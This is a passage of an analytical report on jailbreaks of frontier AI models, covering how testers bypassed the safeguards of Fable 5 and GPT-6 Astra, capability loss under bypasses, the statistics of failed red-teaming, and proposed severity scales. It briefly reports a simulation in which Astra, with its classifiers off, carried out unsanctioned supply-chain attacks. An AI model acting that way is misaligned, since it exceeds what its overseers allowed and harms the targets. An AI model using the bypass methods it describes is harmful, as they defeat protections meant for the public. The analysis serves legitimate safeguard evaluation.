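OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that safeguards at many points can block an attacker who has already completed one step. Capability loss from a bypass can also break the chain, because the model may make a mistake even when every request gets through. An attacker on a long task has to overcome both problems, so measuring only one understates the difficulty.

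### From biology questions to Fable 5

None of the five question sets tests hacking, the ability at issue in the dispute over Fable 5. They also contain only harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. That is plausible but untested. Even when a bypass stops a model from refusing a dangerous request, its answer may be vaguer or less complete, and this wouldn't show up in tests that use only harmless questions.

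The public evidence on cybersecurity is thinner. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with several steps. This shows that the bypass was broad, but not how well the model performed under it. The security vendor Penligent concludes from the institute's later attacks on GPT-5.6 that a successful bypass "may preserve much of the capability" of a model. That would fit the biology results, but it is Penligent's cautious interpretation of the institute's work, not a measurement.

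How much ability a bypass exposes depends on how many kinds of request it unblocks and how well the model then answers them. Even a universal bypass may not unblock every request. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts a bypass as universal if it unblocks more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one bypass unblocks 80% of harmful cyber requests and lowers the model's performance on each by 5%. If all the requests are equally hard, the attacker gets 76% of what the unprotected model would achieve. If another bypass doesn't lower performance but unblocks only 5% of the requests, the attacker gets 5%.

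The 2026 study measured only the quality of the answers. Its results suggest that a broad bypass of a strong model could expose nearly all of the model's ability, at least on short tasks. They don't show that any particular narrow bypass does so.

Amazon's finding probably resembles the second invented example. The technique was reportedly an ordinary request to repair code, so there is little reason to think it made Fable 5 worse at repairing code. Fable 5 may have repaired code about as well as Mythos 5 would have, while the other steps of an intrusion stayed blocked. A low capability loss therefore supports Sacks's claim of near-equivalence less than it first appears to.

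The UK institute's bypass of Fable 5 was more worrying because it worked on clearly offensive tasks. It is unclear why its testers couldn't reliably get a complete attack. Safeguards may have blocked some of the steps, or the model may have made mistakes under the bypass. Better prompting or a stronger model might fix the mistakes, but the blocks would remain until someone found a way past them. Testers could distinguish these causes by giving Mythos 5 the same tasks, with and without the bypass, and counting blocks and wrong answers separately.

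Someone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with little or no loss of capability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that removing refusals from small open-weight models does not necessarily make them worse at harmless tasks. Nikolić and colleagues also found that retraining a model to stop refusing preserved most of its performance. Capability loss therefore offers little protection if someone steals the weights.

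Some ability can also transfer to another model without any bypass. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that answers permitted by one model's safeguards can help build harmful ability in another. Capability loss can't measure this, and a developer that counts only successful bypasses would miss it.

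## How safeguards are tested and what an unsuccessful attack shows

Capability loss matters only once somebody has a bypass. Anthropic's main evidence that a serious bypass is hard to find is that testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal one. How reassuring this is depends on who the testers were, what access they had and who judged their results.

### The stages of a test

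Testers start from a list of behaviours the safeguards should block, because without one they cannot tell whether an answer counts as a failure. Anthropic published a detailed list for Fable 5 only after the model's return. The list excludes some things people often call jailbreaks, such as getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which Anthropic publishes anyway.

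Testers also need to know what the model can do without the safeguards. If the unprotected model can't write a certain exploit, the public version's failure to write it doesn't show that the safeguards work. Mythos 5 provides this comparison for Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted defenders. A bypass that raised the public figure to 47% would therefore recover about half of the difference. Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards, so the figure without any may be higher than 92%.

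Switching safeguards off can also show what a model does on its own initiative. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because the classifiers were off, this finding doesn't show how hard they are to bypass.

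Experts then attack the version that the public can use. The more they can see, the faster they should find weaknesses. OpenAI gave four private teams "grey-box" access to Astra, which showed them how each stage of the safeguards had responded to a request. Its internal testers could often also read the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An ordinary attacker sees much less, though Fable 5 reveals some of the same kind of information that OpenAI's private teams had when it visibly hands over to a weaker model.

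When grading answers, OpenAI first checks how much prohibited behaviour a bypass unblocks and then measures how much capability the model loses. The grading rule can change the result considerably. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and recorded refusals for 82.9% of the requests it thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That count includes "soft" refusals, where the model replied but a jury of AI models judged that it had not really answered. A stricter grader might have counted some of those replies as failures.

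A useful test report also records how much effort the attack took, how many kinds of request it unblocked and whether the developer's monitoring detected it. Tests often leave detection out or measure it unrealistically. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, but a hired tester needs to keep going after hundreds of blocked requests. A test that measures only blocking can therefore make the service's overall protection look weaker than it is. But testers who work openly with the developer have no reason to hide, so catching them doesn't show that the developer would catch an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

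### The hours spent on Fable 5

Reports of the launch mentioned more than 1,000 hours of testing, while Anthropic wrote of "thousands of hours in total" three days later. The figures appear to cover different things. SecurityWeek attributes the 1,000 hours to an external bug bounty, which it says followed extensive internal testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* mentions the internal tests and the bounty together just before giving the figure, so a reader could easily take it for the total.

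Anthropic's larger figure combines the hours of government, private and in-house testers. Its statement doesn't give separate totals, so an hour from an AISI specialist counts the same as an hour from a bounty hunter trying out an idea.

None of these groups found a universal bypass before the launch, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it still knew of none. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

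AISI's testers made partial progress toward a universal bypass within days, so "no universal bypass" doesn't mean that every attack failed. A report that gave only the total hours and the number of universal bypasses would omit this progress, which is probably the most informative result of the exercise.

### How long experts need

AISI has published the time needed to find a bypass for several other models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reported that the time needed to find a universal bypass had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. Davies counts only bypasses that keep working over the many exchanges a harmful project needs. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes what is probably the same change as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

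In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the lab's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This was probably the test in which AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | What AISI's testers achieved | Time |
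|---|---|---|
| An earlier model, 2025 or before | Universal bypass | About 10 minutes |
| A model six months newer | Universal bypass | About 7 hours |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, May 2026 | Hacking tips, probably through a universal bypass | About 6 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Single questions, then some steps of a longer attack | Hours, then about two more days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No published result | No published time |

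These times don't show a steady trend. The safeguards on the May 2026 model took slightly less time to break than the best ones from 2025, though the tests may have covered different fields. The times also become outdated quickly, because developers often fix the weaknesses AISI finds. OpenAI says its collaboration with AISI on biological safeguards is continuing and not tied to any one launch.

Davies also found that protection varied greatly by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted being bypassed. He credits the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards. If safeguards take a long time to bypass in one field, that is therefore little reason to expect the same in another, where the developer may have done less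 work.

Fable 5 held up better than the OpenAI model from May, since AISI spent longer attacking it and got only a partial result. But by the time Davies spoke, AISI had found a way past every system it had tested. Given that record, it seems more likely that the testers ran out of time than that Fable 5 had no universal bypass.

CAISI, the US testing centre, doesn't appear to have published comparable times for any of these models. Anthropic relayed CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards without a number of hours or an account of what CAISI's researchers managed to get.

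### OpenAI's tests of Astra

Neither government has published a time, so the main evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" to bypasses than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the tests behind this claim used a fixed set of hostile prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cybersecurity, compared with 59.0% for Sol. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%.

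These differences are partly a product of the test, because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. The company also ran the test without its production classifiers, so the scores measure only the model's own refusals. In a harder test, which was closer to a persistent attack, automated attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every one of a given number of attempts.

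The four private teams found no bypass of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a bypass to have broad coverage and preserve the model's ability. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get Astra's help with developing exploits, and the company says it has since taken measures against them. OpenAI doesn't say whether these methods met the same criteria, so they don't necessarily contradict the private teams' result. They still show that one group can miss what another finds in the same product.

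OpenAI measured part of its automated testing in computing time, which came to about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, or just over eight days on 1,000 chips. This figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and nobody can convert it into expert hours. OpenAI's use of computing time suggests that human hours may become a less useful measure of effort as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

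### What 1,000 hours without success can rule out

Assume, purely for illustration, that each hour of attack has the same chance p of producing a universal bypass, and that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of getting through 1,000 hours without a success is then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If an attack has a 3 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in each hour of testing, the chance of 1,000 hours passing without a success is about 5%. A higher hourly chance would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 3 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound on the hourly chance of success. For other tests without a success, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of hours.

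The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. But the test can't rule out 3 successes per 1,000 hours, and at that rate a million hours of attack would produce about 3,000 successes. A million hours is conceivable for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent 100 hours trying, they would reach that total. Many of them would presumably find the same few bypasses, but a single bypass could let many people past the safeguards if it spread.

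At the same rate, a single attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 230 hours, or just under six working weeks, and a team of ten would reach the same chance in less than a week.

More testing lowers the bound slowly. If testers attack for 5,000 hours without success, a million hours of attacks could still produce about 600 successes. Lowering the bound to one success per million hours would take 3 million hours of failed attacks, which is about 1,500 years of full-time work for one person. No developer can do that much testing before a launch, which supports Anthropic's decision to rely on detection and repair as well as blocking.

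The result rules out very weak safeguards. If the bounty hunters could have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards as quickly as AISI bypassed the OpenAI model's in May, at about six hours per success, they should have succeeded more than 150 times in 1,000 hours. Having no successes would then be almost impossible, unless they were far less skilled than AISI's team.

### Why the hours are not independent

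The calculation assumes that an attacker is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the hundredth, but people learn. Suppose anyone competent needs 40 hours to understand Fable 5's classifiers and can then bypass them. If 100 testers each worked for 10 hours, they would find nothing in 1,000 hours of testing. The calculation would then give an attacker at most an 11% chance of success in 40 hours, even though a competent attacker would be certain to succeed.

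Government testers have shown that attacks build on each other. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they produced a universal bypass of earlier Anthropic safeguards by automatically improving a less effective one. AISI's progress on Fable 5 fits this pattern. Ten testers who each work for 100 hours are more informative about what a patient attacker could do than 100 testers who each work for 10 hours.

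Testers also differ in skill. Suppose a bypass depends on an insight that some experts have and others never will, and 20 experts spend 50 hours each without success. The total is again 1,000 hours, but the test has sampled only 20 people. By the same method, it can show only that no more than about 14% of such experts could find the bypass. If even 1% could, a well-funded group could find it by recruiting widely.

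Testers who work together may share blind spots, which would further reduce the number of independent attempts. Anthropic's later changes to the safeguards, starting with the 30 June classifier, were also under attack for far less time than the pre-launch total.

Professional testers are much better at getting past safeguards than most users, and some have access that outsiders lack. The bound therefore probably overstates a curious amateur's chance of success, but it probably understates the chance for an intelligence service that can work for months.

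### What "99% blocked" measures

The 99% figure for the classifier added after the withdrawal covers only Amazon's technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't mean that the safeguards block 99% of harmful requests or that 99% of attackers fail, because an attacker who knows that one technique no longer works will look for another.

A classifier may do well on the examples it was trained on, but that doesn't show how well it will handle new ones. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in its fixed set of prompts for Astra by taking half of them from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. Anthropic could similarly publish a figure for how well its classifier handles variations on Amazon's technique that were not in the training data.

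The number of trials matters too. If Anthropic had tried the technique 100 times and the classifier had blocked every attempt, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 3%. Establishing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 trials without a failure, again assuming independent trials.

The model's answers in the remaining cases also need grading, and Anthropic did this itself, judging them too vague to help an attacker. If that is right, even 1% overstates the danger from this technique.

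### Reports since July and who judges them

Anthropic's HackerOne programme takes reports of possible cyber bypasses. Unlike a pre-launch test, it continues while the safeguards and the attackers' methods change. It also reaches people whom Anthropic would never have thought to hire. But someone who finds a powerful bypass may prefer to use or sell it, so a lack of serious reports doesn't show that nobody has one.

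Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports the programme has received or how serious they were. In June, it said that nobody had found a universal bypass. Its September system card made a different claim, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on its new severity scale, so the September claim doesn't rule out bypasses one level below.

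Researchers submit their reports through HackerOne, but Anthropic reviews them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had just launched the model and had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim. The hacker had an interest in making it, since being the first to break a famous product is good publicity.

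Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* argues that the two sides in such disputes can both be honest, because they often measure different things by different standards. Someone who gets a model to say what it would normally refuse to say may call that a bypass, while Anthropic also wants to see harmful output that got past the classifiers.

An independent judge could probably have settled much of the June dispute quickly. With the full transcript and Anthropic's records, the judge could check whether the answers came from Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, whether the classifiers had triggered, and whether the requests were on the list of things to block. An expert could then compare the answers with those from Mythos 5. The public can't do this, partly because publishing a working bypass would give it to attackers. Researchers can often publish the details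 of an ordinary software flaw after a company repairs it, but a bypass may still work on other models or in a slightly different form even after the company blocks it.

Hired testers are only partly independent, because the developer pays them and decides what they can see. Government testers have less reason to flatter a company. AISI has publicly reported bypasses of leading models, which counts in its favour. CAISI also has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5, so it would be awkward for CAISI to judge a dispute about that restriction.

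Outsiders can at least examine how developers report their tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews how transparent and verifiable the card is, and compares it with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian research centre behind the review did not test the models. Such a review can identify a claim that lacks evidence, but someone with access still has to find out whether the claim is true.

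On 30 June, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, with help from its staff during testing. It also promised to let them independently test the safeguards it builds in response to significant bypasses. It did not promise that anyone would publish the results. If the results stay private, the public will still have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

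## How to measure whether an exposed ability is unique

A bypass does little harm if it gives attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5 in June, and in July it proposed a severity scale on which a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. When testers compare the exposed model with other models, the result depends on which tasks and models they choose and when they run the tests.

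### Eight other models

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests. It reported that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and named three. All eight models it listed could also produce the single exploit demonstration.

| Developer | Reproduced the exploit demonstration | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities |
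|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 | Kimi K2.7 |

The Kimi result matters most because attackers can run Kimi, the only open-weight model in the table, beyond any developer's control. The Haiku result suggests that the demonstration was easy, since Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive Anthropic model.

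If the comparison is accurate, what Amazon got from Fable 5 was worth almost nothing to an attacker. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and did not say how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers gave the models a whole program or only the file containing the flaw. If a model finds a flaw only once in 50 attempts, someone has to check 50 answers to identify the right one. And if the testers provided only the flawed file, they had already done part of the search.

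The comparison has little outside support. The blogger thezvi also wrote that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but he relied on Moussouris's description of the report and on Anthropic. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed that the bypass was minor at most but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun.

The comparison also can't show what the technique would have produced on harder tasks. Haiku 4.5 can reproduce Amazon's demonstration, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the technique gave access to 1% of Mythos 5's lead over other models or to all of it. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" fairly describes Amazon's results, but a claim about what the technique could do needs evidence from tasks that the weaker models fail.

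### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long rated flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so that everyone knows which to fix first. No similar scale existed for bypasses when Lutnick restricted Fable 5. A few days after the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had developed with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale scores a bypass on four axes.

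| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
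| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Of these axes, capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so it is lower if an expert has to sort good answers from bad ones, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models.

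The evaluator adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

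The tutorial example gets CJS-0 because of a special rule. If capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops there and rates the bypass CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. For any other bypass, evaluators can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if the calculation seems to understate the danger, for example because the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or because the developer has no quick way to stop the technique. It is unclear whether they can also raise a CJS-0 rating given under the special rule.

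If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would get CJS-0. But an ordinary request to repair code is easy to make, works on many programs and, since June, is public knowledge. If there is even a small capability gain, those three axes could add a lot to the total. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether raters judge the gain to be zero or slightly above zero, which is hard to establish from a few easy examples.

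The rule is sensible, but it becomes risky if evaluators score only the outputs they have seen instead of what a technique can unlock. In Anthropic's example, finding the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious uplift in December 2021, but a model that finds it today with its safeguards bypassed gets CJS-0.

A score of zero is right if testers are measuring the danger of being told about Log4Shell today. But a model that could have found Log4Shell before anyone else might also find the next flaw of that kind. If testers try the bypass only on old, famous flaws, they will keep getting zero even when the model is dangerous on new ones. Anthropic writes that severity depends on the capabilities a bypass unblocks, so testers should give a zero only after attempts at something hard have failed.

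The draft may also undervalue help for beginners, because capability gain is highest when a bypass helps experts. Schneier thought Fable 5's main advance was that it required less skill from its user. A bypass that turns thousands of amateurs into competent intruders may do more damage than one that saves a few experts some time, even if experts learn nothing from it.

### Later and rival scales

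*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed another set of four axes. Three of them roughly correspond to Anthropic's. "Universality" is similar to breadth, "unlocks" covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could get it elsewhere, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass.

The fourth axis, "depth", is more distinctive. It measures whether a bypass works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out largely by itself. Anthropic covers this only indirectly, by noting that a broad technique is more likely to work for every step of an attack. Depth would have been useful in June, because it separates the UK AI Security Institute's early success on single questions from its later, unreliable progress on longer attacks.

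CNAS also wants someone other than the developer to do the rating. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of bypasses, reproduce each bypass and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. With this process in place, officials could have made their own version of Anthropic's comparison. Without it, CNAS notes, the severity of Amazon's finding was still in dispute two weeks after the order.

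In November, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of an industry-wide framework for rating the severity of bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. OpenAI's membership is significant because Techzine had noticed in July that the company was missing from Anthropic's list of partners.

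*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's framework to CVSS. The Forum's framework uses ratings from 0 to 3, while Anthropic's draft used levels from 0 to 4. Capability gain is still the deciding factor, and the baseline still changes. The Forum invited comments until 21 December, so the details may change.

The baseline keeps moving, so somebody has to keep measuring it. Anthropic's list of eight models was already dated by late November, when Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among its newest releases. Gray Swan tests each new model and publishes the results, which is the kind of regular measurement a scale like this needs. But its benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse measure how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, not how much better the model's answers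 are than another model's.

### "Not uniquely good" and better than every other model

In June, security experts signed an open letter saying that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. Anthropic benefited from both claims, since the first helped its case for restoring Fable 5 and the second advertised Mythos 5.

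The two claims can both be true, because a model can be the best at something without being the only one that can do it. For example, in February, Anthropic's Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Opus 4.6 was notably better than earlier models at finding serious vulnerabilities, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had found more than 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software. The signatories quoted by CyberScoop therefore had good reason to write that AI was already doing this work before Mythos. Mythos 5 may still find flaws that Opus 4.6 misses, but a list of what each model has found doesn't show how many.

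Anthropic has a stronger case on exploits, because Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. But both models are Anthropic's, so the test doesn't show that Mythos 5 is better than every other company's model. Showing that would require giving the same tasks to models from several developers under the same conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks come closer to this. They test whether a model can break into a network of computers and reach its goal without human help, which takes many steps. Kahn reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's networks. But the Frontier Model Forum writes that a version of GPT-5.5 has also solved one of the institute's complex networks. It adds that GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token (the small chunks of text that models read and write) across a range of tasks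 that models did by themselves.

These results suggest that the Mythos models had the ability first, but OpenAI soon had a model that could do some of the same work, perhaps more cheaply. The Forum concludes that the performance of the latest models does not reflect a sudden jump in ability. Its members build those models and don't want governments to treat any of them as an emergency, but the GPT-5.5 result is consistent with the Forum's conclusion.

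It also matters who can use the rival model. An ability that only two companies have, both behind safeguards, is still unavailable to most attackers. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI's Daybreak offered similar help with finding and patching flaws, yet Lutnick took no action against it. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but Daybreak is for vetted defenders, so it doesn't help attackers who can't get access.

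For attackers, the most important alternatives are models they can download. The UK institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Mythos 5, an open-weight model would match it between October 2026 and January 2027. The gap could well be longer for the hardest tasks, because an estimate based on many tasks can fail to reflect a few that only the best model completes.

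The letter is therefore right about finding flaws in general and about much of what models did in 2026, but it overstates its case about writing difficult exploits. Anthropic is probably right that Mythos 5 was the best model in June, although its published comparisons don't show by how much it beat OpenAI's. How dangerous a bypass of Fable 5 would be depends on whether it works for the tasks on which Mythos 5 was ahead, and neither claim settles that.

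### An experiment on unpatched code

thezvi proposed a direct test in June. It starts with valuable software that people really use and in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw, although Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The flaw must still be unpatched. He says that many such cases exist. Someone then tries to exploit the software through Fable 5, using Amazon's technique and without knowing where the flaw is or what kind it is. Other people try the same with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

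This design avoids the main problems with Amazon's examples. The rival models have already failed the task, so a better model can outperform them. Because nobody has published the flaw, a scanner is unlikely to detect it, and it is unlikely to be in the models' training data. The person using Fable 5 doesn't know the answer, so they can't steer the model towards it and then credit the model with the discovery.

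| Fable 5 with the technique | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Often succeeds | Fail | The technique exposes a unique ability |
| Often succeeds | Succeed about as often | The technique exposes an ability, but it is not unique |
| Fails | Fail | The technique doesn't reach the ability, at least in these testers' hands |

thezvi writes that testers will either find uplift or not, but a few additions would make the result much easier to interpret. Some participants should use Mythos 5. If they fail too, the task was too hard for the people involved, and Fable 5's failure shows nothing about its safeguards. Others should use an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7, since that is what an attacker can fall back on. The organisers should also assign people to models at random, because a skilled tester with a weak model may beat a beginner with a strong one.

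The way the organisers choose targets could make an ability look unique when it isn't. Suppose GPT-5.5 can exploit a flaw in 30% of attempts. It would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the flaw would then go on the list of flaws that only Mythos can exploit. The rival models therefore need new attempts during the experiment, and earlier failures shouldn't count.

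One or two targets wouldn't be enough either. If Amazon's technique gave Fable 5 a 20% chance of success on each target, testers who tried 10 targets would still fail on all of them about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). They would need 14 targets to bring that chance below 5%.

The experiment is also dangerous, because success would produce a working exploit for software that people are using. Testers would have to work on isolated copies and tell the software's maintainers what they found. They couldn't publish the details until the maintainers had released a fix. Once published, a flaw couldn't be used in the next test. Government testers are probably best placed to run the experiment, since they can handle such material and some already have early access to the models.

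Nobody appears to have published such a test. Testers could still run one, but Anthropic would first have to restore the safeguards as they were on 11 June, because its newer classifier blocks the technique almost every time. The result would apply only to Amazon's technique. Testers could learn more from the bypass that the UK institute found before the launch. That bypass already worked on offensive tasks, so it had a better chance of reaching what makes Mythos 5 different.

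### Marginal risk

The severity scale and the experiment both measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − total risk without it

This comparison is a good way to decide what to do about a single model. If Kimi K2.7 can do everything that a bypassed Fable 5 does, withdrawing Fable 5 takes a tool away from defenders and barely slows attackers. An official who looks only at what Fable 5 can do would miss this, and might spend weeks on a harmless finding before getting to a more serious one.

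The method works badly when several developers use it at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1% if every capable model has strong safeguards and 5% if at least one does not. Two companies sell capable models with weak safeguards, so the risk is 5%. If only one strengthens its safeguards, attackers use the other's model and the risk is still 5%. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds no risk, although the two together add 4 percentage points.

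Small steps cause a similar problem. Suppose each new model is 5% more capable than the best one already available, and everyone considers 5% too little to worry about. After 15 such releases, capability has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A scale with a moving baseline can then give a low rating to a bypass that would have been alarming at the start, even though it is now more dangerous in absolute terms.

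Safeguards on other models affect the baseline too. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It published the results on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

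Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against what is widely available. If anyone can bypass Gemini 3.1 Pro for $300, it is reasonable to count its dangerous abilities as widely available. The weakest safeguards on the market would then help set the baseline for other developers' models, and a bypass of Fable 5 would get a lower rating because Google's safeguards were poor. But leaving such models out of the baseline would ignore what attackers can already do.

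This part of the baseline can also fall. If Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, improve their safeguards, attackers lose access to those models' dangerous abilities, whereas an open-weight model stays available permanently. When a developer cites a badly protected rival, the rival could still fix that problem. FAR.AI proposes a common minimum standard made up entirely of defences that leading developers already use. In the example with A and B, such a standard would reduce the risk to 1%, because both companies would have to act.

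Techzine doubts that common rules can work when Chinese developers of open-weight models have no reason to follow them. This seriously limits what any standard can achieve, but the objection is weaker for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet, because a standard could keep the baseline down until open-weight developers catch up.

### What developers' frameworks say about rivals

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out which abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards the company will then apply. Governments increasingly rely on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades 12 of them on 65 criteria, notes that new laws treat them as a way to hold companies to account. A framework's clause about rivals therefore matters for legal accountability as well as company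 policy.

In principle, the frameworks tie safeguards to a threshold of ability. A developer tests whether a model has reached the threshold and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains. Judging whether a model could enable harm requires a baseline for comparison. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from a common practice.

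OpenAI used two baselines in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It measured whether a model helps novices with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, so later AI models don't raise the baseline. It also reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it was loosening its safeguards, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

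These conditions are better than none, but the test of overall risk is a test of marginal risk. In the example above, company A could pass it easily, since loosening its safeguards doesn't change that risk while B's model is unprotected. The promise to stay more protective than the rival does limit how far A can go, but not by much if the rival has almost no safeguards.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, a company using this rule can avoid the highest level without announcing an exception.

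The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, reduces some testing duties for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies when a rival has behaved badly.

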